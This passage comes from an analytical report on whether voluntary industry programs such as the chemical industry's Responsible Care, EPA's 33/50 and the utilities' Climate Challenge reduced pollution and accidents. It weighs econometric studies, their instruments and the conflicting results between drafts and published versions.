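The calculation goes wrong if the instrument affects pollution other than through membership. Suppose the owners under strict rules also learned how to run all their plants more cleanly. The difference of 2 units would then include the effect of this learning as well as that of membership, and dividing by 0.2 would multiply the error by five.

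Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used two sets of instruments. One set describes the other plants that the same company owns, including how much of their pollution is subject to strict federal standards, how dirty their sectors are, and what kind of neighborhoods they are in. For example, if Dow comes under political pressure in New Jersey, it may value Responsible Care more and join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member's plant too, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner. These instruments are valid only if a company's plants do not pass on cleaner methods to each other. That is a strong assumption, since large companies and programs like Responsible Care are supposed to spread good methods. The instruments also work only for companies with more than one plant.

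The other set covers every plant. It consists of the share of other plants in the same narrow sector that belonged to members, whether the owner was in the association before the program began, and whether the owner was a member the year before. Using it requires assuming that past membership affects a plant's pollution today only by making present membership more likely. This is plausible for a firm that joined in 1985 for the lobbying, but less so for membership the year before, because that is nearly always the same as membership this year. Whatever unmeasured trait led a firm to belong last year probably still affects how it runs its plants.

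Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran the standard check for whether the instruments contradict one another and found no contradiction. The check can't detect a flaw that all the instruments share, and the researchers acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

### From 5% to 15.9%

This study's working paper and the article published in 2013 report different results. The working paper covers 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms. Its main outcome is toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, and it compares plants that polluted equally the year before. In a regression that ignores self-selection, members' plants were about 24% dirtier than non-members'. When instruments were used to correct for self-selection, the gap shrank to about 5% and was no longer statistically significant, with a range from 2% cleaner to 12% dirtier. Self-selection therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the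 apparent harm from membership.

The working paper's abstract gives more prominence to an increase of 7–9%. That figure comes from splitting the years into blocks.

| Estimate | Members' plants compared with similar non-members' plants | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, no correction for self-selection | 24% more pollution per employee | Yes |
| Working paper, main estimate | 5% more | No |
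| Working paper, 1990–1995 only | 7% more | Only at the looser 10% level |
| Working paper, 1990–1992 and 1999–2001 | 9% more in each | Only at the looser 10% level |
| Working paper, 1993–1995 and 1996–1998 | 5% and 2% more | No |
| Published article, total pollution | 15.9% more | Reported as the main finding |
| Published article, pollution intensity | 15.1% more | Reported alongside it |

The published article covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms over the same years, and its estimates are about three times the working paper's. Differences in what was measured explain only a little of the gap between 7–9% and 15.9%. The smaller figures are for pollution per employee in selected years and the larger one is for total pollution over the whole period, but the published figure for pollution intensity is almost as high, so the analysis itself must have changed. The sample grew by 543 plants,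 and the published article lists early association membership and the share of members in the industry as its instruments for the full sample, without mentioning membership the year before.

The estimate also depends heavily on the statistical model. In the working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried giving each plant its own baseline instead of comparing plants with equal pollution the year before. This raised the estimate from 5% to 11%, which was still not statistically significant. Because reasonable changes in method move the estimate this much, it is a poor guide to how much harm membership did, if any. The direction of the result is more consistent. They also tried total pounds, releases to water and land, and smaller groups of plants that reported every year, and never found that membership significantly reduced pollution.

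### Why members' average fell faster

A footnote in the working paper seems to contradict these findings. Between 1990 and 2000, the average pollution intensity of members' plants fell by 11.8% a year, against 2.6% a year for other plants. Over ten years, these rates compound to a fall of about 71% for members and 23% for non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compare their estimates with the industry's overall decline, but they don't explain why members did no better, or did worse, in the adjusted comparison when their unadjusted trend was so much better.

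The most likely reason is that a few very dirty plants dominate the average. Across all plants, the standard deviation of pollution per employee was about ten times the mean, which can happen only if a few plants are far above the rest. For example, if one of ten members' plants emits 1,000 units per employee and the other nine emit 10 each, the average is 109. If the dirtiest plant then halves its emissions and the others each emit 5% more, the average falls by 45%, to about 59, although nine of the ten plants got worse. The regression measures proportional changes and gives each plant equal weight, so it would show almost no improvement.

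Members' plants emitted about three times as much per employee as other plants over the period, so they had more to cut. The regression accounts for this, unlike the raw trend. The set of plants also changed. Between 1988 and 2001, the number of member firms rose only from 126 to 142, but the number of plants they owned rose from 804 to 1,199. If a member bought a clean plant, the members' average fell without any plant reducing its pollution.

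The raw trend arguably matters more to the people who breathe the air, because halving the emissions of one very dirty plant does more good than small changes at nine clean ones. But it does not show that the program caused the reductions, because the owners of the dirtiest plants also had the most to fear from regulators and neighbors, and new federal standards in the 1990s required chemical plants to match the best pollution control in their category.

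When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger let the effect of membership vary, membership appeared less harmful at plants that had polluted more the year before. This fits the view that peer pressure and shared know-how help poor performers most. The effect was small, however. Membership was estimated to reduce emissions significantly in about 1% of the yearly records for members' plants, and to increase them significantly in about a third. The effect also did not depend on the size of the plant or the firm, although the incentive view predicts more improvement at large firms.

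### Other explanations for the gap

Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which could distort a comparison of the two groups' cuts. Companies estimate their own TRI figures, and the estimates can be wrong. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from government monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the readings.

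Differences in reporting could explain members' slower improvement only if members became more careful over time. A constant difference would not be enough. If members always report everything and non-members always report 80%, a real cut of 10% appears as 10% in both groups. But a member that reported 80% of its emissions at first and all of them later could cut its true emissions from 100 to 80 and show no change. This is possible, because the pollution prevention code required members to keep an inventory of their releases, and a company that starts looking for leaks tends to find some. Neither study can rule it out, but members' reporting would have had to keep improving for years to explain a gap that lasted through the 1990s.

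Diminishing returns are a less convincing explanation for members' slower progress. If members had already made the cheap reductions by 1990, they should have been cleaner than similar firms that year, but they were dirtier. They also hadn't been improving noticeably faster than other firms before then. King and Lenox note that the argument could still hold if members only looked dirtier because they reported more fully or needed fewer workers for the same output. Members would then have had fewer cheap reductions left than their scores suggest.

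King and Lenox's weakest data are on how much each plant produced. The TRI does not include output, so they measured size by number of employees. They had actual counts only for 1996 and estimated the earlier years by working backwards, mostly using the ratio of each year's production to the previous year's, which plants report. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found this ratio close to useless. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% should report 0.8, but might write 8 or 80. If the plant had 100 workers, a ratio of 0.8 would imply 125 workers the year before, while a ratio of 80 would imply one or two, making its emissions that year look enormous for its size.

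Random errors like these usually hide a difference between two groups rather than create one. They could help explain why King and Lenox's results with separate baselines were not significant, but they don't explain well why members did significantly worse in the main model. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger avoided the faulty ratio by using yearly employee counts from a commercial database. Employee counts are still an imperfect substitute for output, since a plant that replaces workers with machines will look dirtier per employee even if it pollutes no more per ton of product. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found no evidence of a reduction in total pollution, which is not divided by employees.

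Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accept that their method would understate the program's effect if non-members also benefited from it, for example through new pollution-control technology that anyone could buy. They would still expect members, who shared methods with each other, to have gained more.

The closest thing to a later re-analysis is *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado that follows chemical plants from 1995 to 2010. The draft tests the outside certification that members had to obtain from 2005, so it doesn't repeat the comparison with the years before the program. It shows that members' plants emitted more than other plants throughout the period, while emissions in both groups fell. It is not fully independent of the earlier work, because King supplied the list of member firms up to 2001.

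King and Lenox concluded that members "do not improve faster than non-members", and they advised caution about any claim that the program had made its members worse. Vidovic and colleagues go further than this when they also place King and Lenox among the researchers who found voluntary programs counterproductive.

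## Accidents, and what outside certification changed

Responsible Care was also supposed to prevent accidents, and the evidence on accidents is more favorable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, estimate that membership cut serious accidents at members' plants by 69% between 1988 and 2001. The same two economists found no reduction in members' pollution. They point out that after the 2010 BP oil spill, a national commission recommended the program as a model for offshore drilling before anyone had tested whether it reduced accidents.

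### Fewer accidents than the model predicts

The study counts accidents that killed at least one worker or hospitalized at least three, which employers had to report to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Finger and Gamper-Rabindran linked these reports to pollution and employment records for 2,963 chemical plants and found 304 accidents in 14 years, or about 1.3 a year for every 100 plants.

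Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimated benefit is relative to the number of accidents members' plants would have had outside the program. The study adjusts for factors including each plant's size, unionization, pollution, and past OSHA inspections and fines.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used an instrument to correct for self-selection. This time it was the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, for which federal law requires especially strict controls. As in their pollution study, they expected firms already bound by strict rules to find the program cheaper to join. They argue that the share should not affect accidents directly, because equipment that burns off or absorbs fumes does not stop a worker from falling or a reactor from building up pressure.

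They then estimated two equations together, one for whether a firm belonged to the program and one for whether a plant had an accident, and allowed unmeasured traits to influence both. The results suggest that the traits that made firms more likely to belong also made accidents more likely. Although members had a higher accident rate, the estimated effect of membership after accounting for those traits is a large reduction in accidents.

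| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members, model with the program | Members, model without the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 |
| Process or code-related accidents | 0.74 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The second row covers fires, explosions, leaks and pressure accidents, plus any accident in which inspectors cited a rule that overlaps with the program's codes. These are 212 of the 304 accidents. The last column can't be right, because it shows 6.70 accidents of this kind at members' plants but only 4.31 of all kinds. The estimates are imprecise enough to produce this contradiction. Those in the first two rows are significant only at the looser 10% level, and the estimate for fatal accidents is not significant.

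A simpler method, which matches members' plants with non-members' plants that have similar recorded traits, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Compared with members' actual rate, that is a cut of about 30%. A reduction of this size is more believable, though matching can't correct for unmeasured traits.

The estimated savings are even less reliable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put them at $180 million to $800 million a year, assuming $26 million in property damage per accident. They got the upper figure by multiplying the larger estimate by 1,037 plants, which counts every plant that a member owned at any time in the study. The data contain only about 566 members' plants in an average year, and using that number lowers the upper figure to about $440 million. In addition, many of the accidents were falls and other routine injuries that would have damaged little property.

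Later work gives more reason for caution. In the appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) fitted a similar model to a different sample of plants for 1995–2004. They found no significant advantage for members, and the estimate was in the direction of more accidents. In an earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), they suggest that the program may have worked mainly in its early years, or that other firms had since caught up.

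The other reason is that the instrument predicted membership in opposite directions in the two studies. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found that firms with a high share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to be members, but in the 1995–2004 sample such firms were somewhat less likely to be. Li and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that firms already paying for strict controls would not want the added cost of a voluntary program. An instrument can work in either direction, but an explanation for one direction lends it little support when researchers can explain the other equally well.

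The evidence that membership reduced accidents is therefore positive but weak, though still better than the evidence on emissions.

### Why a firm might prevent accidents but not pollution

An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment, stops its production and raises its insurance premiums. If a safety practice lowers a plant's yearly chance of a $26 million accident from 2% to 1%, it saves the firm an average of $260,000 a year. The firm gains if the practice costs less than that each year, whatever its competitors do. Free-riding is much less of a problem when the firm that pays for safety gets most of the benefit.

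Toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the firm. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that the law did not regulate several TRI chemicals, so firms often saved nothing by releasing less of them. Reducing emissions also tends to require new equipment or a redesigned process. Better supervision and maintenance can prevent many accidents more cheaply, and workers have an interest in helping.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran say a firm may need a program to pursue safety, even when safety is profitable, because senior managers sometimes overlook it. They cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which federal investigators blamed on cost-cutting and production pressure from executives. Even without penalties, the program's signed yearly reports, regional meetings of executives and safety self-audits could remind senior managers that safety is in the firm's interest.

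This explanation fits both sets of results, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran did not measure managers' attention or firms' insurance costs to test it. It applies less well to a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, where most victims were outside the plant and the harm could exceed what the firm was able to pay.

### From self-assessment to outside audits

In the program's first years, members graded themselves. Optional reviews followed in the 1990s, starting in 1996 according to Li and colleagues, or 1994 according to Nash. People from other companies in the industry visited a member's headquarters and plants to review them. More than 60% of members took part, according to Debra Phillips, who ran Responsible Care for the association and described its history in *Quality Digest* magazine in 2006. The reviewers checked whether a company had systems for meeting its goals and obeying the law. Vidovic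 and colleagues explain that the reviewers did not look for violations or measure emissions.

Members had promised to tell the public about their environmental and safety policies. In 1992 the campaign group U.S. PIRG tested this by telephoning 192 of their plants with nine questions. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded and that 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, ten years after the program began, only 25% of the plants were willing and able to give the information that the program required, so most were still breaking the promise. U.S. PIRG was looking for failures, and a plant that doesn't answer questions by telephone may still be safe, but openness was one of the few promises that an outsider could test.

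By 2002 the association had its own reasons to change the program. Phillips writes that 87% of the program's requirements went beyond the law in 1988 but only 25% did in 2002, because regulation had caught up. Performance had leveled off in some areas, and few people outside the industry recognized or supported the program, which led to calls for independent oversight. According to King's account, published by the Tuck School of Business, after some initial resistance to his and Lenox's findings, the association replaced the program's leadership and designed a system for disciplining and helping members that did not comply.

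Members argued intensely over third-party certification, in which an accredited auditor from outside both the firm and the association checks compliance. No other national chemical association among the 52 that ran versions of Responsible Care required it. The industry was in a downturn, and companies did not want to pay for another audit. Some members worried that certification would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork. Others objected, fairly as it turned out, that management systems had not been shown to improve performance.

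The board approved certification in June 2002. Audits became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to complete its first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years. A company could choose either the association's own Responsible Care Management System or RC14001, which adds health, safety and security to the international environmental standard ISO 14001.

### What an auditor certifies

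An auditor certifies that a company has a working management system. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019) lists the requirements. The company must have a written policy and a method for identifying its hazards and deciding which matter most. It must set goals with deadlines and name the people responsible for them. It must also train its staff, prepare for emergencies, audit itself, trace the causes of serious failures and have senior managers review the whole system.

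Like the original codes, the requirements set no emissions limit and no minimum reduction. The company decides what to measure, how to measure it and "the criteria against which the organization will evaluate" its performance. It also decides how often to check that it is obeying environmental and safety law.

Suppose a plant emits 500 tons of solvent a year and aims to cut that by 2% in three years. It manages 1%, works out why it fell short and writes a plan to do better. An auditor could find that this plant meets the standard, while a plant that halved its emissions but kept no record of its goals or internal audits would fail.

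Certification still helps catch false reports. Under self-assessment, a company could claim to have an emergency plan or a training program when it had neither, but an auditor who visits the plant would probably notice. In the earlier ten-firm example, audits would raise the chance of catching a member with no safety system, but not one whose system has modest goals.

### Comparing members before and after

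Because certification became compulsory at a known date and only for members, researchers could study it with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in members' results after that date and subtract the change in non-members' results over the same years:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a new federal rule. It also removes permanent differences between the groups, so it does not matter that members' plants were dirtier to begin with. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without certification.

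The estimated effect of certification can depend on whether changes in emissions are measured in tons or percentages. In a hypothetical case, average emissions fall from 150 tons to 105 at members' plants and from 60 to 42 at non-members' plants. In tons, the effect is (105 − 150) − (42 − 60) = −27, which suggests that certification worked. In percentages, the effect is zero because both groups cut emissions by 30%, and members' plants cut more tons only because they started with higher emissions.

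In an early draft, Vidovic and colleagues reported this kind of split, with a significant fall in pounds emitted but no significant change in the rate of decline. In the 2019 published version, which supersedes the draft, they followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. The result held in several models with different assumptions, including ones that use instruments to correct for self-selection.

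Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their study of accidents. Their 2018 article compares 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms over the same years and finds no significant effect on the probability of an accident. The appendix reports the same for the number of injuries and hospitalizations. There was little to detect, since the counts were low even in the larger sample used in their 2014 draft.

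| Serious accidents per year, whole sample | 1995–2004 | 2005–2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' plants | 3.2 | 3.8 | +0.6 |
| Non-members' plants | 5.9 | 6.0 | +0.1 |

These are raw counts, and the number of plants in the sample varied, so they are only a rough guide. Two or three more or fewer accidents would change the pattern. Members had no accidents in 2004, before certification, and none again in 2009.

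Accidents were so rare that the study could have missed a real benefit. For the larger sample, the estimated effect in the appendix is 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, and its standard error implies a 95% range from 0.46 fewer to 0.64 more. Members' plants averaged 0.81 over the whole period, so the range includes a halving of their accident rate. The study is good evidence that certification did not greatly improve safety, but it can't rule out a worthwhile improvement.

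One result in the appendix, however, is what one would expect if certification had worked. When Li and colleagues applied the Finger and Gamper-Rabindran model to 2005–2010 alone, members appeared to have fewer accidents than non-members, a difference significant at the 10% level. But the model depends on the doubtful instrument, and it shows no significant advantage for members over 1995–2010 as a whole.

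King was more optimistic about the reforms and wrote that his recent research seemed to show a positive effect. The article he cites found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems. But it came out in 2005, when the first compulsory audits were just beginning, so it could not have tested them.

### Why certification may have changed little

The emissions result most likely occurred because auditors did not check emissions. Members had to prove that they set goals, but they could keep choosing easy ones. This can't fully explain the result, because some studies have found that plants certified to ISO 14001, whose auditors also check management systems, reduced their pollution more than other plants did. However, most of those plants had chosen to seek certification, while Responsible Care members had to accept it or leave the association.

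Existing law may also have limited what the program could add. If three-quarters of the program's requirements were already legal obligations in 2002, non-members had to meet most of them too. An audit would then mainly confirm that members were complying with the law.

Li and colleagues suggest that auditors had little to correct on accidents because firms were already following the safety requirements out of self-interest. Their 2014 draft went further, arguing that certification helps where a program is failing, as with pollution, but adds nothing where it already works. They based the claim about failing programs on the early emissions draft, and the published result no longer supports it.

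How the studies define certification may be part of the explanation. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. In 2006, Phillips expected about 300 plant certifications by the end of the first round, but members owned far more plants. The accident study counts all of a member's plants as certified from 2005. If audits improved only the plants that auditors visited, averaging over all members' plants would make the effect look smaller.

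Timing could have a similar effect, because members knew in 2002 that audits were coming, and a company that prepared early would have made some of its improvements before 2005. Those improvements would count toward the period before certification. The association also refused to supply membership data for 2002 to 2004, so Li and colleagues had to assume that firms listed in both 2001 and 2005 had belonged throughout.

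Neither study could examine how strict the auditors were. Companies pay the auditors who inspect them, so an auditor that fails too many companies risks losing business. The association requires auditors to be accredited and trained, which may limit the problem.

### The program today

Charlotte Bertrand, an official of the American Chemistry Council, testified to Congress that participation is still compulsory for the council's more than 150 members. Each member must pass an outside audit in every three-year cycle. DNV, a company that carries out these audits, says they must cover at least the headquarters and "an appropriate sample" of manufacturing sites.

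A company can choose how closely an auditor watches it between these audits. Another auditing firm, NSF, offers a certificate that requires yearly follow-up visits, but members that do not want the visits can choose a "statement of conformity" instead. Under the rules in *Sector Specific Scheme Requirements RC 14001 RCMS*, this statement confirms only that the system met the standard on the day of issue.

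Audits of any one plant seem to be infrequent. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 audits at members' facilities since 2004, or roughly 90 a year. The previous year's edition, *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers* (2025), refers to nearly 1,200 facilities. If that number had been constant, the average facility would have been audited about once every 13 years, though auditors probably visit some sites much more often than others.

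The American Chemistry Council presents the program as a success. In *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (July 2026), it reported that members' rate of recordable injuries and illnesses had fallen by 26% since 2017 and had reached a record low for the third year in a row, in figures it has collected since 1993. It also cited government data to describe members as five times safer than manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than "the overall business of chemistry".

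These ratios can be consistent with the OSHA records, in which members' plants had more serious accidents than others, because the association's rate measures injuries relative to the amount of work done, while the accident studies count accidents per plant. Members' plants tend to be larger, so they can have more injuries even at a lower rate. For example, if a member's plant has 1,000 workers and 10 injuries a year, and a non-member's plant has 100 workers and 3 injuries, the member has a third of the injury rate but more than three times as many injuries.

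Even if the ratio is correct, it does not show that the program made members safer, since large companies can afford full-time safety staff whether or not they join. The 26% decline, like the association's emissions figures, comes without a comparable figure for non-members. Recordable injuries also include many minor ones, and they are a poor measure of the risk of a large explosion because a plant can be at risk for years without anyone getting hurt.

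The fact sheets do cover more dangerous events. In the 2026 edition, the most serious process accidents, such as large leaks and fires, were down 24% from 2017, compared with 22% in the 2025 edition. Distribution accidents were down 35% in the 2025 edition but only 26% in the 2026 edition. If both editions use the same starting figure, distribution accidents rose by about 14% in a year, from 65% of the 2017 level to 74%. Revised data could also explain the change. The July announcement does not mention distribution.

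Most of the environmental gains the association reports are in intensity, meaning emissions or energy use relative to production. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that intensity has fallen since 2017 by 14% for greenhouse gases and 39% for sulfur oxides. A company that cuts its emissions per ton of product by 14% but makes 20% more product emits about 3% more in total.

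## What happened in other voluntary environmental programs

The evidence on Responsible Care comes only from the chemical industry. If members of other voluntary programs also made little extra progress, the cause is probably how such programs work rather than something specific to that industry.

### 33/50, a national goal without individual duties

In February 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 program, the first of its voluntary programs. The goal was to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Releases included waste that a plant shipped elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The agency invited about 7,500 companies across manufacturing. According to EPA (1999), 1,294 companies joined. They were only 13% of those eligible, but their plants had produced more than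 60% of the releases.

Members chose their own targets, and some joined without a numerical one. Companies that missed their targets or dropped out faced no penalty. Members received a certificate, a mention in EPA's reports and some technical help. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) doubt that the wider public noticed who had joined, since even a researcher had to make an effort to find out.

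EPA tracked progress with the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which covered members and non-members alike, but nobody verified the figures. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) cites a sample of plants in which 24% had changed how they estimated their releases between 1989 and 1990. These changes seem to have lowered reported releases by a net 27%.

Reported releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, and the country reached the 50% goal a year early. EPA credited the reduction mainly to the members.

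| Change in releases of the 17 chemicals | 1988–1990, before the program | 1990–1995, during the program |
|---|---|---|
| All members | −20.5% | −54.6% |
| Members that missed their pledges | −14.8% | +1.1% |
| Non-members | −7.1% | −35.8% |

The second row covers 186 of the 779 companies whose pledges EPA could measure. They had promised to cut 54 million pounds but cut only 14 million, all of it before the program began. Any program will have some members that do badly, and picking them out afterwards makes them look like a distinct type. Still, nearly a quarter of the companies with measurable pledges made no progress on average as members, while non-members cut their releases by more than a third.

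Measuring from 1988 let companies count reductions they had already made. GAO calculated that, of the reductions claimed by 1992, 40% came before the program existed and 26% came from companies outside it.

Members were also improving faster than non-members before they joined. EPA's totals work out to members cutting releases by about 11% a year before the program and 15% a year during it, while non-members cut theirs by about 4% and 8%. Both groups' yearly rates rose by four or five percentage points, so this rough comparison provides no evidence that membership mattered. But it uses only two years of data from before the program, and EPA believed the program had influenced some companies that never joined.

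### Why economists disagreed about 33/50

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms from 1991 to 1993. After correcting for self-selection, they found that membership significantly reduced toxic releases. It also raised investors' expectations of long-run profit but lowered firms' current return on investment, which suggests that members were spending money on something.

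In 2007 Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not Madhu Khanna, who wrote the 1999 study) examined more industries over the whole life of the program. They argued that the effect vanished once they allowed for reductions that firms had made before 1991 and for changes common to all firms in a given year. Innes and Sam also allowed for such yearly changes but found a larger effect than Khanna and Damon had, so the yearly changes alone do not explain the disagreement.

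Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995. They estimate that the program cut members' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, compared with less than 19% in Khanna and Damon's study. Most of the effect came in 1992, which they treat as the program's first year.

An effect this large is hard to reconcile with EPA's totals. Members' releases fell by 55% between 1990 and 1995. If the program accounted for 45 percentage points of that, members would have cut only about 10% without it, even though non-members cut 36% and members had been cutting faster than non-members beforehand. The comparison is inexact because Innes and Sam weighted chemicals by toxicity and covered a small share of the companies, but I would treat their figure as an upper limit.

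Part of the dispute concerns two of the 17 chemicals, which damage the ozone layer. The United States was banning their production by 1996 under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, and releases of the two fell by 86% during the program. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran left them out of a 2006 study and found that the program's effect varied by industry and by whether the pollution went into air, water or land. Among later researchers, Vidovic and Khanna count this result as evidence against the program, and others count it as evidence in favor.

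The ban can't explain the whole decline, since EPA reports that releases of the other 15 chemicals fell by 40% between 1990 and 1995, compared with 25% for TRI chemicals outside the program. But EPA had picked the program's 17 chemicals partly because they were a priority, and they were also due for stricter air-pollution rules, so companies had other reasons to start with them.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a member. EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, a 2008 conference draft by Bi and Khanna, counted 5,832 plants owned by member companies, of which only 1,033 had made commitments of their own. Studies that treated every plant as a participant therefore overstated participation more than fivefold. Bi and Khanna found that the plants that had committed cut their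 releases at a yearly rate 35% higher than other plants did.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, tested whether a plant's commitment reduces pollution when it brings no reward. Using the same kind of plant-level records, they compared 126 plants that had made commitments with 1,908 that had not, all owned by member companies. Every plant shared in its company's good reputation, so a plant gained nothing extra by committing. They found no reliable effect of commitments on pollution.

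That is a narrower question than whether the program worked. A company could have kept its pledge by cutting releases at plants that had made no separate commitment, and this comparison would count those cuts against the program. The estimates are also imprecise. In the first of the study's three main models, committed plants emitted about 43% less, with a 95% range from 75% less to 29% more. One of the other two models showed a significant reduction. The study therefore neither establishes a benefit nor rules one out.

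The choice of companies also matters. Vidovic and Khanna needed financial data, which limited their main sample to publicly traded firms. In that sample, members cut their releases by 42.4% between 1991 and 1995, and non-members by 43.6%. Among all the companies in EPA's records, members cut theirs by 41.8% and non-members by 30.4%. The 11-point gap in the full records was therefore absent from the sample even before any statistical correction.

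To address this problem, Vidovic and Khanna repeated the analysis on 8,583 plants, including those of private companies, and again found no significant effect. When they applied Bi and Khanna's method to these plants, committed plants appeared to pollute more than others, though the result was significant only at the looser 10% level. Because the same method produced opposite results on two versions of the same records, neither result deserves much confidence.

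*Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) proposes that both sides were partly right because members behaved differently. In its model, joining earns a plant some goodwill and lighter regulation but also exposes it to accusations of "greenwashing", or claiming to be greener than it is. That risk rises with the plant's emissions, so a large polluter that joins has to clean up to avoid it, while a small one can enjoy the goodwill and put less effort into cutting pollution.

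They looked for the level of emissions at which behavior changed. Among plants that joined in 1991, those above the level emitted 55% less than they would have outside the program, and those below it emitted 113% more. The average was a 25% reduction. If a large plant would have emitted 100 tons outside the program and a small one 10, the large plant now emits 45 and the small one about 21. Their total falls from 110 tons to 66 even though the small plant is shirking.

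The increase at small plants disappeared when Zhang and Khanna added plants that joined after 1991, which weakens this otherwise attractive explanation. They suggest the level may have differed from year to year, which would obscure the result. Until someone finds the same pattern in other data, I think the reduction at large plants is the more reliable part of the finding.

| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect of taking part |
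|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical firms, 1991–1993 | Significant reduction, under 19% |
| Innes and Sam | 319 manufacturing firms, 1989–1995 | Reduction of more than 45% |
| Bi and Khanna (draft) | 12,463 plants, 1988–1995 | Yearly rate of reduction 35% higher |
| Vidovic and Khanna | 2,034 plants of member firms, 1991–1995 | No reliable effect |
| Zhang and Khanna | Plants that joined in 1991 and non-members | Average reduction of 25%, with increases at small emitters |

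Together, the studies suggest that the 33/50 program more likely than not had a modest benefit, which is a better record than Responsible Care's. The difference may come from the programs' designs. 33/50 had a numerical goal for named chemicals, and anyone could follow a plant's progress in the TRI.

### Climate Challenge and the late joiners

Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry's trade associations. In 1993 President Clinton promised to return the country's greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and the administration was considering tradable emission permits. The utilities hoped to show that they could manage without regulation. The department encouraged them by stating on the program's website that an effective voluntary effort might remove the need for a law.

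The associations signed a general agreement in 1994, and 124 agreements with individual utilities followed. Each utility decided how much to promise and reported its progress to the department every year. The promises included running plants more efficiently and switching to cleaner fuels. The department reviewed the reports but could not punish a utility that fell short, and members could leave at any time "without penalty". The signatories accounted for about 60% of the industry's generation and carbon emissions in 1990.

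Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider studied 50 large utilities in the program's first two years and found that members did not cut emissions significantly more than non-members. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) followed 132 utilities through 2000 and also found no significant difference overall between members and non-members.

The results depended on when members had joined. Early joiners signed at a ceremony in March 1995, attended by Vice President Al Gore, after more than a year of negotiating the rules. They reduced their emissions significantly more than non-members, but utilities that signed later did no better than non-members.

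Early joiners were more visible, had closer links to the trade association and faced more political pressure in their home states. They had also invested more in environmental improvements before the program began. The department had suggested that reductions under the program might be credited against future legal limits, so a utility that was already cutting emissions had a reason to record its reductions early.

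A late joiner could gain respectability by appearing on the same list as earlier members, and staying off the list had become risky. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group named Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because the company had not joined.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the late joiners' behavior symbolic cooperation, which this report calls symbolic adoption. They infer this from emissions and did not observe what happened inside the companies, so a utility might have tried to cut emissions and failed. The program's effect on the early joiners is also unclear, since these firms had already invested in cleaner generation and were under more pressure, and might have continued cutting emissions without it.

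In 33/50 too, the plants that joined first, in 1991, made the largest reductions, according to Bi and Khanna's draft. Those that joined later did not cut significantly more than non-members. But EPA had invited the biggest polluters first and followed up with them more persistently. About 64% of those companies joined, compared with less than 14% of smaller ones. Early joiners therefore had more to cut and got more attention from the agency, and companies only partly chose when they joined.

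### Sustainable Slopes and the ski industry

The National Ski Areas Association launched Sustainable Slopes in 2000. Ski areas that joined endorsed environmental principles on subjects such as water use, energy and wildlife, and assessed their own progress. The association set no specific performance standards, sent no outside inspectors and had no penalty for members that did nothing. The program closely resembled early Responsible Care in these respects.

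Ski areas don't file TRI reports, so Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon used grades that a coalition of environmental groups had given to ski areas in the western United States. In *Is Greener Whiter?* (2004), they reported two findings consistent with adverse selection: members tended to have lower grades than non-members, after allowing for self-selection, and ski areas under more pressure from federal and state government were more likely to join.

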